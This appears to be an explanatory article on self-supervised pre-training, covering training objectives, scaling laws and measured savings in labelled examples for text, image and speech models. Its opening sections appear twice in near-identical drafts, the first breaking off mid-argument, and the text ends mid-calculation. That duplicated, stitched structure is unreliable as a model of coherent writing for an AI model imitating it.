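# Pre-training on unlabelled web data: how it saves labelled examples, and the criticism that it needs too much data

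## Learning from unlabelled data, and two ways to count examples

Self-supervised pre-training trains a machine-learning model to predict hidden or upcoming parts of unlabelled data, such as web pages, photographs or recorded speech, before it is trained for a particular task. Developers then apply the model to a downstream task, such as sorting film reviews into favourable and unfavourable, and it typically needs far fewer examples of that task than a model trained from scratch. All large language models begin this way. Critics accept that pre-training saves examples of the downstream task, but object that it only moves the need for data to the first stage. A leading model is pre-trained on tens of trillions of tokens (units of text, on average somewhat shorter than an English word), while a child hears roughly a hundred million words.

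Pre-training reduces the number of labelled examples a model needs. A labelled example is an input that a person has paired with the right answer, such as a photograph marked "cat" or a recording with its transcript. In supervised learning, the model produces an answer for each input, and an algorithm measures the error against the label and slightly adjusts the model's weights (the numbers inside the network) to reduce it. This works well where labels are plentiful, but people have to make them. ImageNet, the photograph collection behind the advances in image recognition of the 2010s, had 1.2 million training pictures in 1,000 categories, according to Yann LeCun's 2016 inaugural lecture at the Collège de France, *L'apprentissage Profond*. *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2018), which introduced OpenAI's first GPT model, calls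 annotation "time-consuming and expensive". For some tasks, money does not solve the problem. *Self-supervised learning* (LeCun and Ishan Misra, Meta AI, 2021) gives the example of translation for languages with too little labelled material.

But raw data can supply its own labels. In *Unsupervised and Predictive Learning*, McAllester (2017) lists three ways to do this. The next word of a text can be the label for the words before it, the colours of a photograph can be the label for its greyscale version, and the next frame of a video can be the label for the earlier frames. Each is mathematically an ordinary labelling problem, but nobody has to write the labels. Researchers long called such methods "unsupervised learning". LeCun and Misra prefer "self-supervised" because, they argue, the model gets far more feedback this way than in ordinary supervised training.

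### Three training objectives

Most large language models learn by next-token prediction. Given "The lion chases the", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training raises the probability of the token that in fact came next, say "antelope". For a text of $T$ tokens $u_1, \ldots, u_T$ the loss, or average prediction error, is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log P(u_i \mid u_{i-k}, \ldots, u_{i-1}; \Theta)$$

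where $k$ is the number of earlier tokens the model can see and $\Theta$ stands for its weights. A model that gave the right token a probability of one half incurs a loss of 0.69 on that token (with natural logarithms); at one in a hundred, the loss is 4.6. Radford and colleagues write the same objective as a sum of log-probabilities to maximise.

A second objective hides parts of the input and trains the model to predict them from the context on both sides. *BERT* (2018), which made this approach popular for text, picks 15% of the tokens at random, such as "hairy" in "my dog is hairy". It replaces a picked token with a mask marker 80% of the time and with a random token 10% of the time ("my dog is apple"), and leaves it unchanged the remaining 10%. The model has to predict the original token in every case. Because it predicts only 15% of the tokens, it gets fewer learning signals from a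 given text than a next-token model does, and it converges slightly more slowly.

Images are harder to treat in this way. A language model can score every word in its vocabulary, but as LeCun and Misra point out, nobody can list every possible video frame or missing patch and give each a probability. Contrastive learning avoids this problem by comparing representations, the lists of numbers that a network computes from its inputs. For example, one photograph of a car can be made into two views, one cropped and the other with changed colours. SimCLR, the method in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen and colleagues, 2020), trains the network to give these two views similar representations. It also trains the network to make them different from the representations of other photographs' views in the same batch, as *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation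 Learning* (2023) sets out. A batch of $N$ photographs gives $2N$ views, so each view is matched with one partner and contrasted with $2N-2$ views of other photographs. Without this contrast or some substitute, the network could satisfy the objective by giving the same output for every image, a failure that researchers call collapse.

### Three ways of using the result

Using a pre-trained model takes the least computation when its weights stay frozen and a simple classifier is trained on its representations of a modest set of labelled examples. *Unsupervised Learning of Sequence Representations by Autoencoders* (2018) tests this approach on a dataset of Arabic digits. The classifier always trained on the same labelled 20% of the training data, while the underlying network learned without labels from a share that grew from 20% to 100%. Classification improved substantially as that share grew.

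Fine-tuning goes further by continuing to train the model's weights on the labelled examples. Radford and colleagues added one linear layer to turn their model's last representation into a probability for each possible answer, then trained the whole model on each task. Three epochs (full passes over the labelled data) were enough for most tasks. The only new parameters were those for the added layer and a few marker tokens, and the rest started at their pre-trained values.

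In-context learning does not change the model's weights. For example, a user puts a few Chinese words with their English translations into the prompt, then a Chinese word on its own, and the model continues the pattern. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020), the GPT-3 paper, distinguishes few-shot prompts with several demonstrations, one-shot prompts with one, and zero-shot prompts with only an instruction. Brown and colleagues consider one-shot, and sometimes zero-shot, the fairest comparison with people, who often receive tasks that way.

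### Two budgets

Sample efficiency means how few examples a learner needs to reach a stated level of performance. A pre-trained system learns from two sets of examples: the pre-training data, $D$, usually measured in tokens, and the labelled examples of the later task, $n$. When Brown and colleagues describe a trade-off between performance and sample efficiency, they are counting the demonstrations in the prompt, which are $n$. A psychologist comparing the same model with a child may well be counting $D$. Both are using the term correctly, but they can disagree about whether the model is sample-efficient.

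Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters (weights), shows how far the two counts can differ. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens and then tested it on MMLU, a collection of exam-like questions in 57 subjects. With five worked examples per subject in the prompt, it answered 67.6% correctly. Guessing would give 25%, and the paper puts human experts at 89.8%. Five examples in each of 57 subjects make $n$ = 285. Dividing $D$ by $n$ gives about five billion tokens of pre-training for every labelled example.

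The five examples can hardly have taught Chinchilla the subjects, since it scored above 90% on international law, which nobody learns from five questions. A comparison in the same paper with Gopher, an older model with 280 billion parameters, supports this. Gopher used the same amount of computation but about a quarter of the training data, and it scored 60.0% with the same five examples per subject. Since $n$ was equal, the difference in scores must come from what happened before the test, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of data because model size changed along with $D$.

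To describe how size and data together determine a model's loss, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula to the results of more than 400 training runs:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. For example, many words could reasonably follow "The lion chases the". The term $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and $B/D^{\beta}$ is the extra loss from training on a finite sample of text for a finite number of steps. $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants, and the two exponents determine how quickly these terms shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow. Researchers call such a formula a scaling law.

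The original fit gave $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the formula to 240 data points from the same experiments and got different constants. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula predicts poorly when researchers extrapolate from small runs to much larger ones, with errors that grow with the distance. The formula is still the standard reference. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents it along with the rule of thumb drawn from it, that a model should see about 20 tokens per parameter. That ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but developers now often exceed it on purpose to get a small model that is cheap to run.

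The formula describes how well a model predicts text. It does not include $n$, the number of labelled examples, so it does not describe how better prediction reduces the labels needed for a later task.

### From semi-supervised learning to LeCun's cake

Researchers were trying to get more out of few labels long before language models existed. From the 1960s, work in semi-supervised learning, which combines a small labelled set with a large unlabelled one, included experiments with classifiers that label further examples and are then trained on those labels. According to Radford and colleagues, the earliest approaches in language processing computed statistics on words and phrases from unlabelled text and used them as features in a supervised model. Later approaches used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. These transferred knowledge about words but little about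 sentences.

Dai and Le (2015), in *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, carried over a whole network instead. They pre-trained a recurrent network, which reads text one word after another, either to predict the next word or to encode a document as a single list of numbers and then reproduce the document from it (a sequence autoencoder). They then used the resulting weights as the starting point for an ordinary supervised classifier.

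Their most informative test used short film reviews from the website Rotten Tomatoes, with roughly 8,500 labelled sentences for training. Without pre-training, the network misclassified 20.3% of the test sentences. When they used no outside text, autoencoder pre-training left the error unchanged and next-word pre-training raised it slightly. Adding unlabelled reviews from IMDB cut the error to 18.6%, and adding 7.9 million film reviews from Amazon cut it to 16.7%. An earlier team had instead labelled 215,154 additional phrases, and its best system had an error of 14.6%, only 2.1 points lower. Dai and Le stressed that unlabelled data is far cheaper. The comparison doesn't show how much unlabelled text it takes to replace a given number of labels, because the two systems also differed in design. Both sets of unlabelled text were also film reviews, like the test sentences.

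LeCun, then director of AI research at Facebook, turned this hope into a general claim about intelligence. In his 2016 lecture he compared learning to a cake. Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019) records the wording that became famous later in 2016: "If intelligence is a cake, the bulk of the cake is unsupervised learning". Supervised learning was the icing, and reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from occasional rewards, was the cherry.

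The picture rested on an argument about quantities of information. A reward provides a few bits once in a while, a human label provides between 10 and 10,000 bits per example, and predicting the missing parts of a video involves millions of bits. LeCun (2017) argued in *A Path to AI* that the number of examples a large learning machine needs depends on how much information it has to predict from each, so a machine with billions of weights can only get enough from raw data. He cited Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, who remarked that the brain has about $10^{14}$ synapses and a life lasts about $10^9$ seconds, which leaves 100,000 connections to set for every second lived. No teacher supplies labels that fast, so the information would have to come from the senses.

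I find no fault with the arithmetic, but it proves less than the cake suggests.

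## Learning from unlabelled data, and two ways to count examples

Self-supervised pre-training means training a machine-learning model on raw data, such as web pages, photographs or recorded speech, before teaching it a particular task. The model learns to predict hidden or upcoming parts of the data. Developers then apply it to a downstream task, such as sorting film reviews into favourable and unfavourable, and it typically needs far fewer examples of that task than a model trained from scratch. All large language models begin this way. Critics accept the saving but object that pre-training only moves the need for data to the first stage. A leading model is trained on tens of trillions of tokens (units of text, on average somewhat shorter than an English word), while a child hears about a hundred million words.

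Pre-training reduces the need for labelled examples, which are inputs that a person has paired with the right answer, such as a photograph marked "cat" or a recording with its transcript. In supervised learning, the model produces an answer for each input, and an algorithm measures the error against the label and slightly changes the model's weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network) to reduce it. This works well where labels are plentiful, but people have to make them. ImageNet, the photograph collection behind the advances in image recognition of the 2010s, had 1.2 million training pictures in 1,000 categories, according to *L'apprentissage Profond*, Yann LeCun's 2016 inaugural lecture at the Collège de France. *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2018), which introduced OpenAI's first GPT model, calls annotation "time-consuming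 and expensive". For some tasks, money does not solve the problem. *Self-supervised learning* (LeCun and Misra, Meta AI, 2021) gives the example of translation for languages with too little labelled material.

Labels can also come from the raw data itself. McAllester (2017), in *Unsupervised and Predictive Learning*, lists three ways to do this: using the next word of a text as the label for the words before it, the colours of a photograph as the label for its greyscale version, or the next frame of a video as the label for the earlier frames. Each is mathematically an ordinary labelling problem, but no person has to write the labels. Researchers long called such methods "unsupervised learning". LeCun and Misra prefer "self-supervised", arguing that the model gets far more feedback than in ordinary supervised training.

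### Three training objectives

Most large language models learn by next-token prediction. Given "The lion chases the", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training raises the probability of the token that in fact came next, say "antelope". For a text of $T$ tokens $u_1, \ldots, u_T$ the loss, or average prediction error, is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log P(u_i \mid u_{i-k}, \ldots, u_{i-1}; \Theta)$$

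where $k$ is the number of earlier tokens the model can see and $\Theta$ stands for its weights. A model that gave the right token a probability of one half incurs a loss of 0.69 on that token (with natural logarithms); at one in a hundred, the loss is 4.6. Radford and colleagues write the same objective as a sum of log-probabilities to maximise.

Masked prediction hides parts of the input and trains the model to restore them from what remains on both sides. *BERT* (2018), which made this approach popular for text, picks 15% of the tokens at random. In "my dog is hairy", it might pick "hairy". It replaces the picked word with a mask marker 80% of the time and with a random word 10% of the time ("my dog is apple"), and leaves it unchanged the other 10%. The model has to predict the original word in all three cases. Because the model predicts only 15% of the tokens, it gets fewer learning signals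 from a given text than a next-token model and converges slightly more slowly.

Images are harder to treat in this way. A language model can score every word in its vocabulary, but as LeCun and Misra point out, nobody can list every possible video frame or missing patch and give each a probability. Contrastive learning avoids this problem by comparing representations, the lists of numbers that a network computes from its inputs. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen and colleagues, 2020) presents a method called SimCLR, which makes two altered views of each photograph. For a photograph of a car, one view might be cropped and the other might have changed colours. Training pulls the representations of these two views together and pushes them away from those of other photographs in the same batch (*A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning*,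 2023). A batch of $N$ photographs gives $2N$ views, so each view is pulled towards one other view and pushed away from the remaining $2N-2$. Without the pushing or some substitute, the network could satisfy the objective by giving the same output for every image, a failure that researchers call collapse.

### Three ways of using the result

The least compute-intensive way to use a pre-trained model is to freeze its weights and train a simple classifier on its representations of a modest set of labelled examples. *Unsupervised Learning of Sequence Representations by Autoencoders* (2018) reports an experiment that did this with a dataset of Arabic digits. The classifier was always trained on labels for the same 20% of the training data, while the network learned without labels from a share that grew from 20% to 100%. Classification improved substantially as that share grew.

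Fine-tuning also continues to train the model's pre-trained weights on the labelled examples. Radford and colleagues added one linear layer on top of their model to turn its last representation into a probability for each possible answer, then trained the whole model on each task. Three epochs (full passes over the labelled data) were enough for most tasks. The only new parameters were the added layer's weights and the embeddings of a few marker tokens. All other parameters started at their pre-trained values.

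In-context learning does not change the model's weights. For example, a user can write a prompt that lists a few Chinese words with their English translations and ends with an untranslated Chinese word, and the model continues the pattern. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020), the GPT-3 paper, distinguishes few-shot prompts, which contain several demonstrations, from one-shot prompts, which contain one, and zero-shot prompts, which contain only an instruction. It describes one-shot, and sometimes zero-shot, as the fairest comparison with people, who often receive tasks in much the same form.

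### Two budgets

Sample efficiency means how few examples a learner needs to reach a stated level of performance. A pre-trained system learns from both pre-training data ($D$, usually counted in tokens) and labelled examples of the later task ($n$), so its sample efficiency depends on which are counted. When Brown and colleagues describe a trade-off between performance and sample efficiency, they are counting the demonstrations in the prompt, which are part of $n$. A psychologist comparing the same model with a child may well be counting $D$. Both uses of the term are correct, but they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model.

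Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters (weights), shows how much the two counts can differ. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens and tested it on MMLU, a collection of exam-like questions in 57 subjects. With five worked examples per subject in the prompt, it answered 67.6% correctly, compared with 25% for guessing and 89.8% for human experts. Across all subjects, $n$ is only 285 labelled examples, while $D$ is 1.4 trillion tokens, or about five billion tokens of pre-training per labelled example.

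The five examples can hardly have taught the model the subjects. Chinchilla scored above 90% on international law, for example, which is more than anyone could learn from five questions. The same paper's comparison with Gopher, an older model with 280 billion parameters, supports this reading. Gopher was trained with the same amount of computation but about a quarter of the data, and it reached 60.0% with the same five examples per subject. Since $n$ was equal, the difference must come from what happened before the test, but the experiment changed both model size and $D$, so it does not isolate the effect of data.

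To describe how size and data together determine a model's loss, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula to the results of more than 400 training runs:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain even for an ideal predictor, because many words could reasonably follow a phrase like "The lion chases the". The term $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and $B/D^{\beta}$ is the extra loss from training on a finite sample of text for a finite number of steps. The constants $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from the fit, and the two exponents determine how quickly each extra loss shrinks as $N$ or $D$ grows. Researchers call such a formula a scaling law.

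The original fit gave $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the formula to 240 data points from the same experiments and got different constants. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula predicts poorly when researchers extrapolate from small runs to much larger ones, and that the error grows with the distance. The formula is still the standard reference, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) teaches it along with the rule of thumb that a model should see about 20 tokens per parameter. That ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but developers now often exceed it on purpose to get a small model that is cheap to run.

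The formula describes how well a model predicts text. It does not include the number of labelled examples, $n$, so it does not describe how better prediction reduces the labels needed for a later task.

### From semi-supervised learning to LeCun's cake

Researchers wanted to get more out of few labels long before language models existed. Semi-supervised learning combines a small labelled set with a large unlabelled one, and from the 1960s researchers experimented with classifiers that label more examples themselves and then train on those labels. In language processing, as Radford and colleagues recount, the earliest approaches computed statistics on words and phrases from unlabelled text and passed them to a supervised model as features. Later approaches used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent single words. These transferred knowledge about words but little about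 sentences.

Dai and Le (2015), in *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, carried over a whole network instead. They pre-trained a recurrent network, which reads text one word after another, either to predict the next word or to encode a document as a single list of numbers and then reproduce the document from it (a sequence autoencoder). They then used the resulting weights to initialise an ordinary supervised classifier.

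Their most telling test used short film reviews from the website Rotten Tomatoes, with roughly 8,500 labelled examples for training. Without pre-training, the network misclassified 20.3% of the test set. When no outside text was used, autoencoder pre-training left the error at 20.3%, or 19.3% after further tuning, and next-word pre-training made it slightly worse. Adding unlabelled text produced larger gains. Reviews from the film site IMDB cut the error to 18.6%, and 7.9 million film reviews from Amazon cut it to 16.7%. An earlier team had instead labelled 215,154 additional phrases, which brought its best system's error to 14.6%. That is 2.1 percentage points lower than the best result with unlabelled text, but Dai and Le stressed that unlabelled data is far cheaper. The comparison does not show precisely how much unlabelled data can replace a given amount of labelled data, because the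 earlier team's system had a different design. The unlabelled text was also closely related to the task, since both the IMDB and Amazon data were film reviews.

LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, turned the same hope into a general claim about intelligence. He compared learning to a cake in his 2016 lecture. Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019) records the wording that became famous later in 2016, "If intelligence is a cake, the bulk of the cake is unsupervised learning". Supervised learning was the icing, and reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from occasional rewards, was the cherry.

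The picture rested on an argument about quantities of information. A reward carries a few bits once in a while, a human label carries 10 to 10,000 bits per example, and predicting the missing parts of a video involves millions of bits. In *A Path to AI*, LeCun (2017) argued that the number of examples a large learning machine needs depends on how much information it has to predict, so a machine with billions of weights can get enough information only from raw data. He supported this with a remark by Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, that the brain has about $10^{14}$ synapses and a life lasts about $10^9$ seconds, which leaves 100,000 connections to set per second. No teacher supplies labels at that rate, so the information would have to come from the senses.

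The arithmetic shows where the information could come from, but not how much of it is useful. LeCun himself called the millions of bits "unreliable" in his slides. The argument also fits text less well than video. One token from a vocabulary of 40,000, roughly the size that Radford and colleagues used, carries at most about 15 bits, which is near the bottom of LeCun's range for human labels. Language models gained a vast number of targets that needed no human labelling, but each was fairly small. Reinforcement-learning researchers had a different objection. Synced describes their reply as a picture of a cake covered in cherries, meaning that a machine can draw many reward signals from its experience. In 2016 the claim was still mostly a plan for research, and LeCun conceded in the lecture that nobody yet knew how to do unsupervised learning well.

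### Where the positions part

Hardly anyone now disputes that pre-training lowers $n$, but people disagree about how to count $D$. One pre-trained model can serve thousands of tasks, so its defenders divide $D$ among them, whereas a critic who compares the model with a child counts all of it. It is also unclear what to count for the child, because evolution and years of seeing and hearing come before any task that a psychologist sets. It also matters whether a learner of this kind needs trillions of tokens or whether present training methods waste most of them.

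*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes in-context learning as a way to activate knowledge from pre-training. If the last few examples only do that, a small $n$ is unsurprising and is little evidence of an ability to learn something new. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that researchers once took older systems' failure at few-shot tasks as evidence that people learn by building models from prior knowledge, and that large language models now excel at such tasks. If they excel only at tasks that pre-training has already covered, the older contrast with people still holds for other tasks.

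## The case for pre-training: measured savings in labelled examples

To measure how many labels pre-training saves, researchers train two models on the same task, one pre-trained and one from scratch (starting from random weights), and repeat this with different numbers of labelled examples. They can then compare accuracy at the same number of labels, or measure the saving directly by counting the labels each model needs to reach the same accuracy. If the pre-trained model needs 100 labels to reach the accuracy that the other reaches with 1,000, pre-training has in effect multiplied the labelled data by ten. That multiple depends on the unlabelled data used for pre-training and on how good the from-scratch model is, and published comparisons differ a lot in both.

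### A hundred labelled texts

In *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, Howard and Ruder (2018) reported that a pre-trained model given 100 labelled examples could match one trained from scratch on 10,000. In their method, ULMFiT, a language model first learns to predict the next word on 28,595 Wikipedia articles, which contain 103 million words, about as many as a child hears. It then continues this training on text from the target task, and finally learns to classify from labelled examples.

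The size of the saving depended on which texts were used in the second stage. When that stage used only the 100 labelled texts, the model matched one trained from scratch on 10 times as many labels for IMDb film reviews and 20 times as many for AG, a set of news items sorted by topic. When it also used unlabelled texts from the task (50,000 reviews or 100,000 news items), the multiples rose to 100 on IMDb and 50 on AG. The hundredfold saving therefore requires a large stock of unlabelled film reviews as well as Wikipedia. The from-scratch models might also have needed fewer labels with training settings of their own, since Howard and Ruder reused the settings they had tuned for their method.

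The first GPT model and BERT made fine-tuning the usual approach to tasks such as question answering. But strong results still typically took thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples per task, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. GPT-3 needed far fewer to match BERT. On SuperGLUE, a benchmark of eight language-understanding tasks, GPT-3 scored 71.8 on average with 32 examples per task in the prompt, or 256 across all eight. BERT-Large scored 69.0 after fine-tuning on 125,000 examples. On a separate development set, GPT-3 passed BERT-Large with fewer than eight examples per task.

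This saving is relative to BERT-Large, which was also pre-trained, and GPT-3 was more than 500 times larger. The 256 examples replaced 125,000 only at a level of performance well below that of the best fine-tuned system at the time, which scored 89.0. Results also varied widely by task. GPT-3 scored 92.0% on a commonsense reasoning task where BERT-Large scored 70.6%, but it scored lower than BERT-Large on four of the eight tasks.

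### What a prompt is worth

A prompt can save labels by describing the task. Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, measured this by fine-tuning a pre-trained model, RoBERTa-large, in two ways. One version had a new classifier layer, which has to learn from the labels what each class means. The other had a prompt that turned the task into filling a blank. For example, the model would read a passage about posthumous marriage and a question about whether one can marry a dead person in France, then fill the blank with "Yes" or "No". Both versions were trained on sets ranging from ten examples to the full dataset.

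Le Scao and Rush then averaged the horizontal distance between the two learning curves. In symbols, the advantage of the prompt is

$$\frac{1}{a_{\max}-a_{\min}}\int_{a_{\min}}^{a_{\max}} \left[\,n_{\text{head}}(a)-n_{\text{prompt}}(a)\,\right] da$$

where $n_{\text{head}}(a)$ and $n_{\text{prompt}}(a)$ are the numbers of labelled examples that the classifier version and the prompt version need to reach accuracy $a$, and the integral runs over the accuracies that both reach. The prompt was worth about 3,500 examples on MNLI, a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another. It was worth about 750 on BoolQ, the yes-or-no task above, and 90 on CB, a small entailment dataset. MNLI has 392,702 training examples, so the prompt replaced less than 1% of them. CB has only 250, and there the prompt replaced more than a third.

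A further test replaced the answer words with random first names, so that the model had to learn from labels which name meant "yes". On CB, this reduced the prompt's saving from 90 labelled examples to 12. On MNLI, the prompt still saved about 3,350. With enough labels, the model could evidently learn the new vocabulary and still benefit from the rest of the prompt. These savings are in addition to any from pre-training, because the models with and without the prompt started from the same pre-trained weights.

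The first few demonstrations in a prompt also tend to help most. *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* (2024) gave DeBERTa, a model trained by masked prediction, between 0 and 32 examples of each SuperGLUE task. Performance improved most steeply between zero and four examples, and the overall trend resembled GPT-3's. Performance declined from about eight examples onward, which the paper attributes mainly to the model's difficulty with inputs longer than 512 tokens.

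### One per cent of ImageNet's labels

In image recognition, researchers could test this by hiding existing labels. In *Data-Efficient Image Recognition with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2019), Hénaff, Srinivas and colleagues pre-trained a network on all of ImageNet's training images without their labels. Their method, CPC, is a form of contrastive learning that cuts an image into overlapping patches and trains the network to predict a patch's representation from those of other patches in the same image. They then trained a classifier with different shares of the labels and compared it with the best of several purely supervised networks of different sizes. The table gives the percentage of test images that each model classified correctly with its first answer.

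| Share of labels used | Trained from scratch | Pre-trained with CPC |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23.1 | 52.7 |
| 2% | 34.8 | 60.4 |
| 5% | 50.6 | 68.1 |
| 10% | 62.5 | 73.1 |
| 20% | 70.3 | 76.7 |
| 50% | 75.9 | 81.2 |
| 100% | 80.2 | 83.4 |

With 1% of the labels, about 13 images per category, the pre-trained model did slightly better than the from-scratch model with 5%. With half of the labels, it did slightly better than the from-scratch model with all of them, so the saving fell from a factor of five to a factor of two. The pre-trained model had over 500 million parameters, compared with about 60 million for the from-scratch model. To check whether size explained the difference, Hénaff and colleagues trained the larger network from scratch on all the labels. It reached 80.3% accuracy, almost the same as the smaller one.

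*Big Self-Supervised Models are Strong Semi-Supervised Learners* (Chen, Kornblith et al., 2020) reports a much larger saving with SimCLRv2, an improved version of SimCLR. The researchers pre-trained a network on ImageNet without labels, fine-tuned it on 1% of the labels, and then used it as a teacher. The teacher gave each unlabelled image a probability for every category, and a student network learned to reproduce these probabilities. With those 12,811 human labels, their best system reached 76.6% accuracy. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, reached the same accuracy when trained from scratch on all 1.28 million labels, but only 25.4% when trained on 1% of them.

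That is a hundredfold saving in labels, but the best system was far larger than a ResNet-50. Chen and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 as the student of a larger network, and it reached 73.9% with 1% of the labels. Pre-training and fine-tuning the ResNet-50 without a teacher gave 57.9%, so much of the small network's saving came from the larger one. From the smallest network they tried to the largest, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points with fine-tuning on 1% of the labels, but by only 4 points with supervised training on all of them. They found this somewhat surprising, since a large network can easily memorise a small labelled set.

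Both experiments had the advantage of using unlabelled images from ImageNet itself, which people had already chosen to fit the 1,000 categories in the test. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such a well-curated dataset may not reflect real applications. Hénaff and colleagues also tested their network on a different task, finding objects in PASCAL VOC images, with 5,011 labelled images for training. Their network, pre-trained without labels, scored 76.6 on the standard accuracy measure, against 74.7 for a network pre-trained with all of ImageNet's more than one million labels, although the two networks differed in architecture.

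### Frozen image models since 2025

More recent work has moved to much larger and less curated image collections. For *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a model with about 7 billion parameters at Meta. According to *Unlocking Generalization in Polyp Segmentation with DINO Self-Attention "keys"* (2025), the model's main training set holds 1.7 billion images drawn from about 17 billion public Instagram images. An automatic procedure selected the images, and the developers added a little ImageNet data. The DINO method shows different views of the same image to two networks, a student and a teacher, and trains the student to match the teacher's output.

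Siméoni and colleagues then froze the model and trained only additional components for each task. They scored 66.1 on COCO, a standard test of object detection, and 63.0 on ADE20k, which tests whether a model can assign every part of an image to a category. Both results beat specialised systems whose developers had fine-tuned the whole network. They also applied the same training algorithm to satellite images and outperformed earlier methods. In one respect this is a stronger result than SimCLRv2's, because the main network no longer had to be trained on labelled examples for these tasks. But the scores come from full benchmarks rather than progressively smaller labelled sets, so we can't work out from them how few labels would have been enough.

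The same distinction between trainable weights and labelled examples applies in medicine, where labels are expensive because clinicians have to make them. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) keeps the 7-billion-parameter model frozen and trains only a small classifier with about 2.1 million parameters, roughly 0.03% of the total. *Benchmarking DINOv3 for Multi-Task Stroke Analysis on Non-Contrast CT* (2025) likewise keeps a smaller DINOv3 model frozen and trains light components for each task. Training fewer weights should help when labels are scarce, because the labels have less to determine. However, a saving in labels can be measured only by varying the number of labelled scans, not the number of trainable weights.

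### Ten minutes of transcribed speech

Speech recognition systems in 2020 needed thousands of hours of transcribed recordings to perform acceptably, and most of the world's nearly 7,000 languages have far less. *wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) showed that ten minutes of transcribed recordings could be enough in a favourable case. During pre-training, the network converts a recording into a sequence of representations and hides about half of them. For each hidden one, it is trained to pick the correct match from a set that also contains 100 wrong ones from the same recording.

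They pre-trained the network on 53,200 hours of English audiobook recordings, which would take about six years to play. They then fine-tuned it on 48 transcribed recordings averaging 12.5 seconds. On Librispeech, a standard test made from audiobooks, the system had a word error rate of 4.8% on clear recordings and 8.2% on harder ones. (The word error rate counts wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken.)

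The system also used unlabelled text, through a separate language model that helped to choose likely word sequences. Without any language model, the error rates were 40.2% and 38.7%, too high for most uses. A much simpler language model, based on counts of four-word sequences, reduced them to 6.6% and 10.3%. Ten minutes of transcripts taught the network a good deal about how sounds map to letters, but the low error rates also required a large body of English text.

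Baevski and colleagues also pre-trained the same network on 960 hours of unlabelled audio, less than 2% of the original amount. With the stronger language model, the error rates rose by only 2.0 and 2.6 percentage points, to 6.8% and 10.8%. Better methods can also improve results without more data. *data2vec* (2022) compared smaller models that all learned from the same 960 hours of audio and ten minutes of transcripts, with the simpler language model. Its method had error rates of 7.9% and 12.3%, compared with 9.1% and 15.6% for wav2vec 2.0.

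Baevski and colleagues give no from-scratch result for ten minutes of transcribed speech, so the saving at that point can't be calculated exactly. The closest comparison is with an earlier method that trained on its own transcripts of unlabelled speech. That method had error rates of 4.2% and 8.6% with 100 hours of human transcripts, while wav2vec 2.0 reached 3.9% and 7.6% with the same amount of unlabelled audio and one hour of human transcripts, a hundredth as much.

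Baevski and colleagues hoped their method would extend speech recognition to many more languages. Their test supports this only in part, because English has vast amounts of recorded speech and text, and both the training and test recordings were audiobooks. For a language with few recordings and little written text, the method would probably need more than ten minutes of transcripts to work as well.

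### How the saving shrinks as data accumulates

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, found a formula for how much pre-training is worth at different amounts of task data. They trained language models of many sizes in two ways. Some learned to predict Python code from scratch, and others first learned from 24 billion characters of English text and then fine-tuned on Python. For each fine-tuned model, they asked how much additional Python a from-scratch model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss. They call this amount the effective data transferred, $D_T$, and fitted it with

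$$D_T = k\,(D_F)^{\alpha}\,N^{\beta}$$

where $D_F$ is the number of Python characters used for fine-tuning and $N$ is the number of parameters, leaving out those for the vocabulary and word positions. For transfer from English text to Python, the fitted constants are $k = 1.9 \times 10^4$, $\alpha = 0.18$ and $\beta = 0.38$.

Take a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python. The formula gives

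$$D_T = 1.9\times10^4 \times (3\times10^5)^{0.18} \times (4\times10^7)^{0.38} \approx 1.4\times10^8$$

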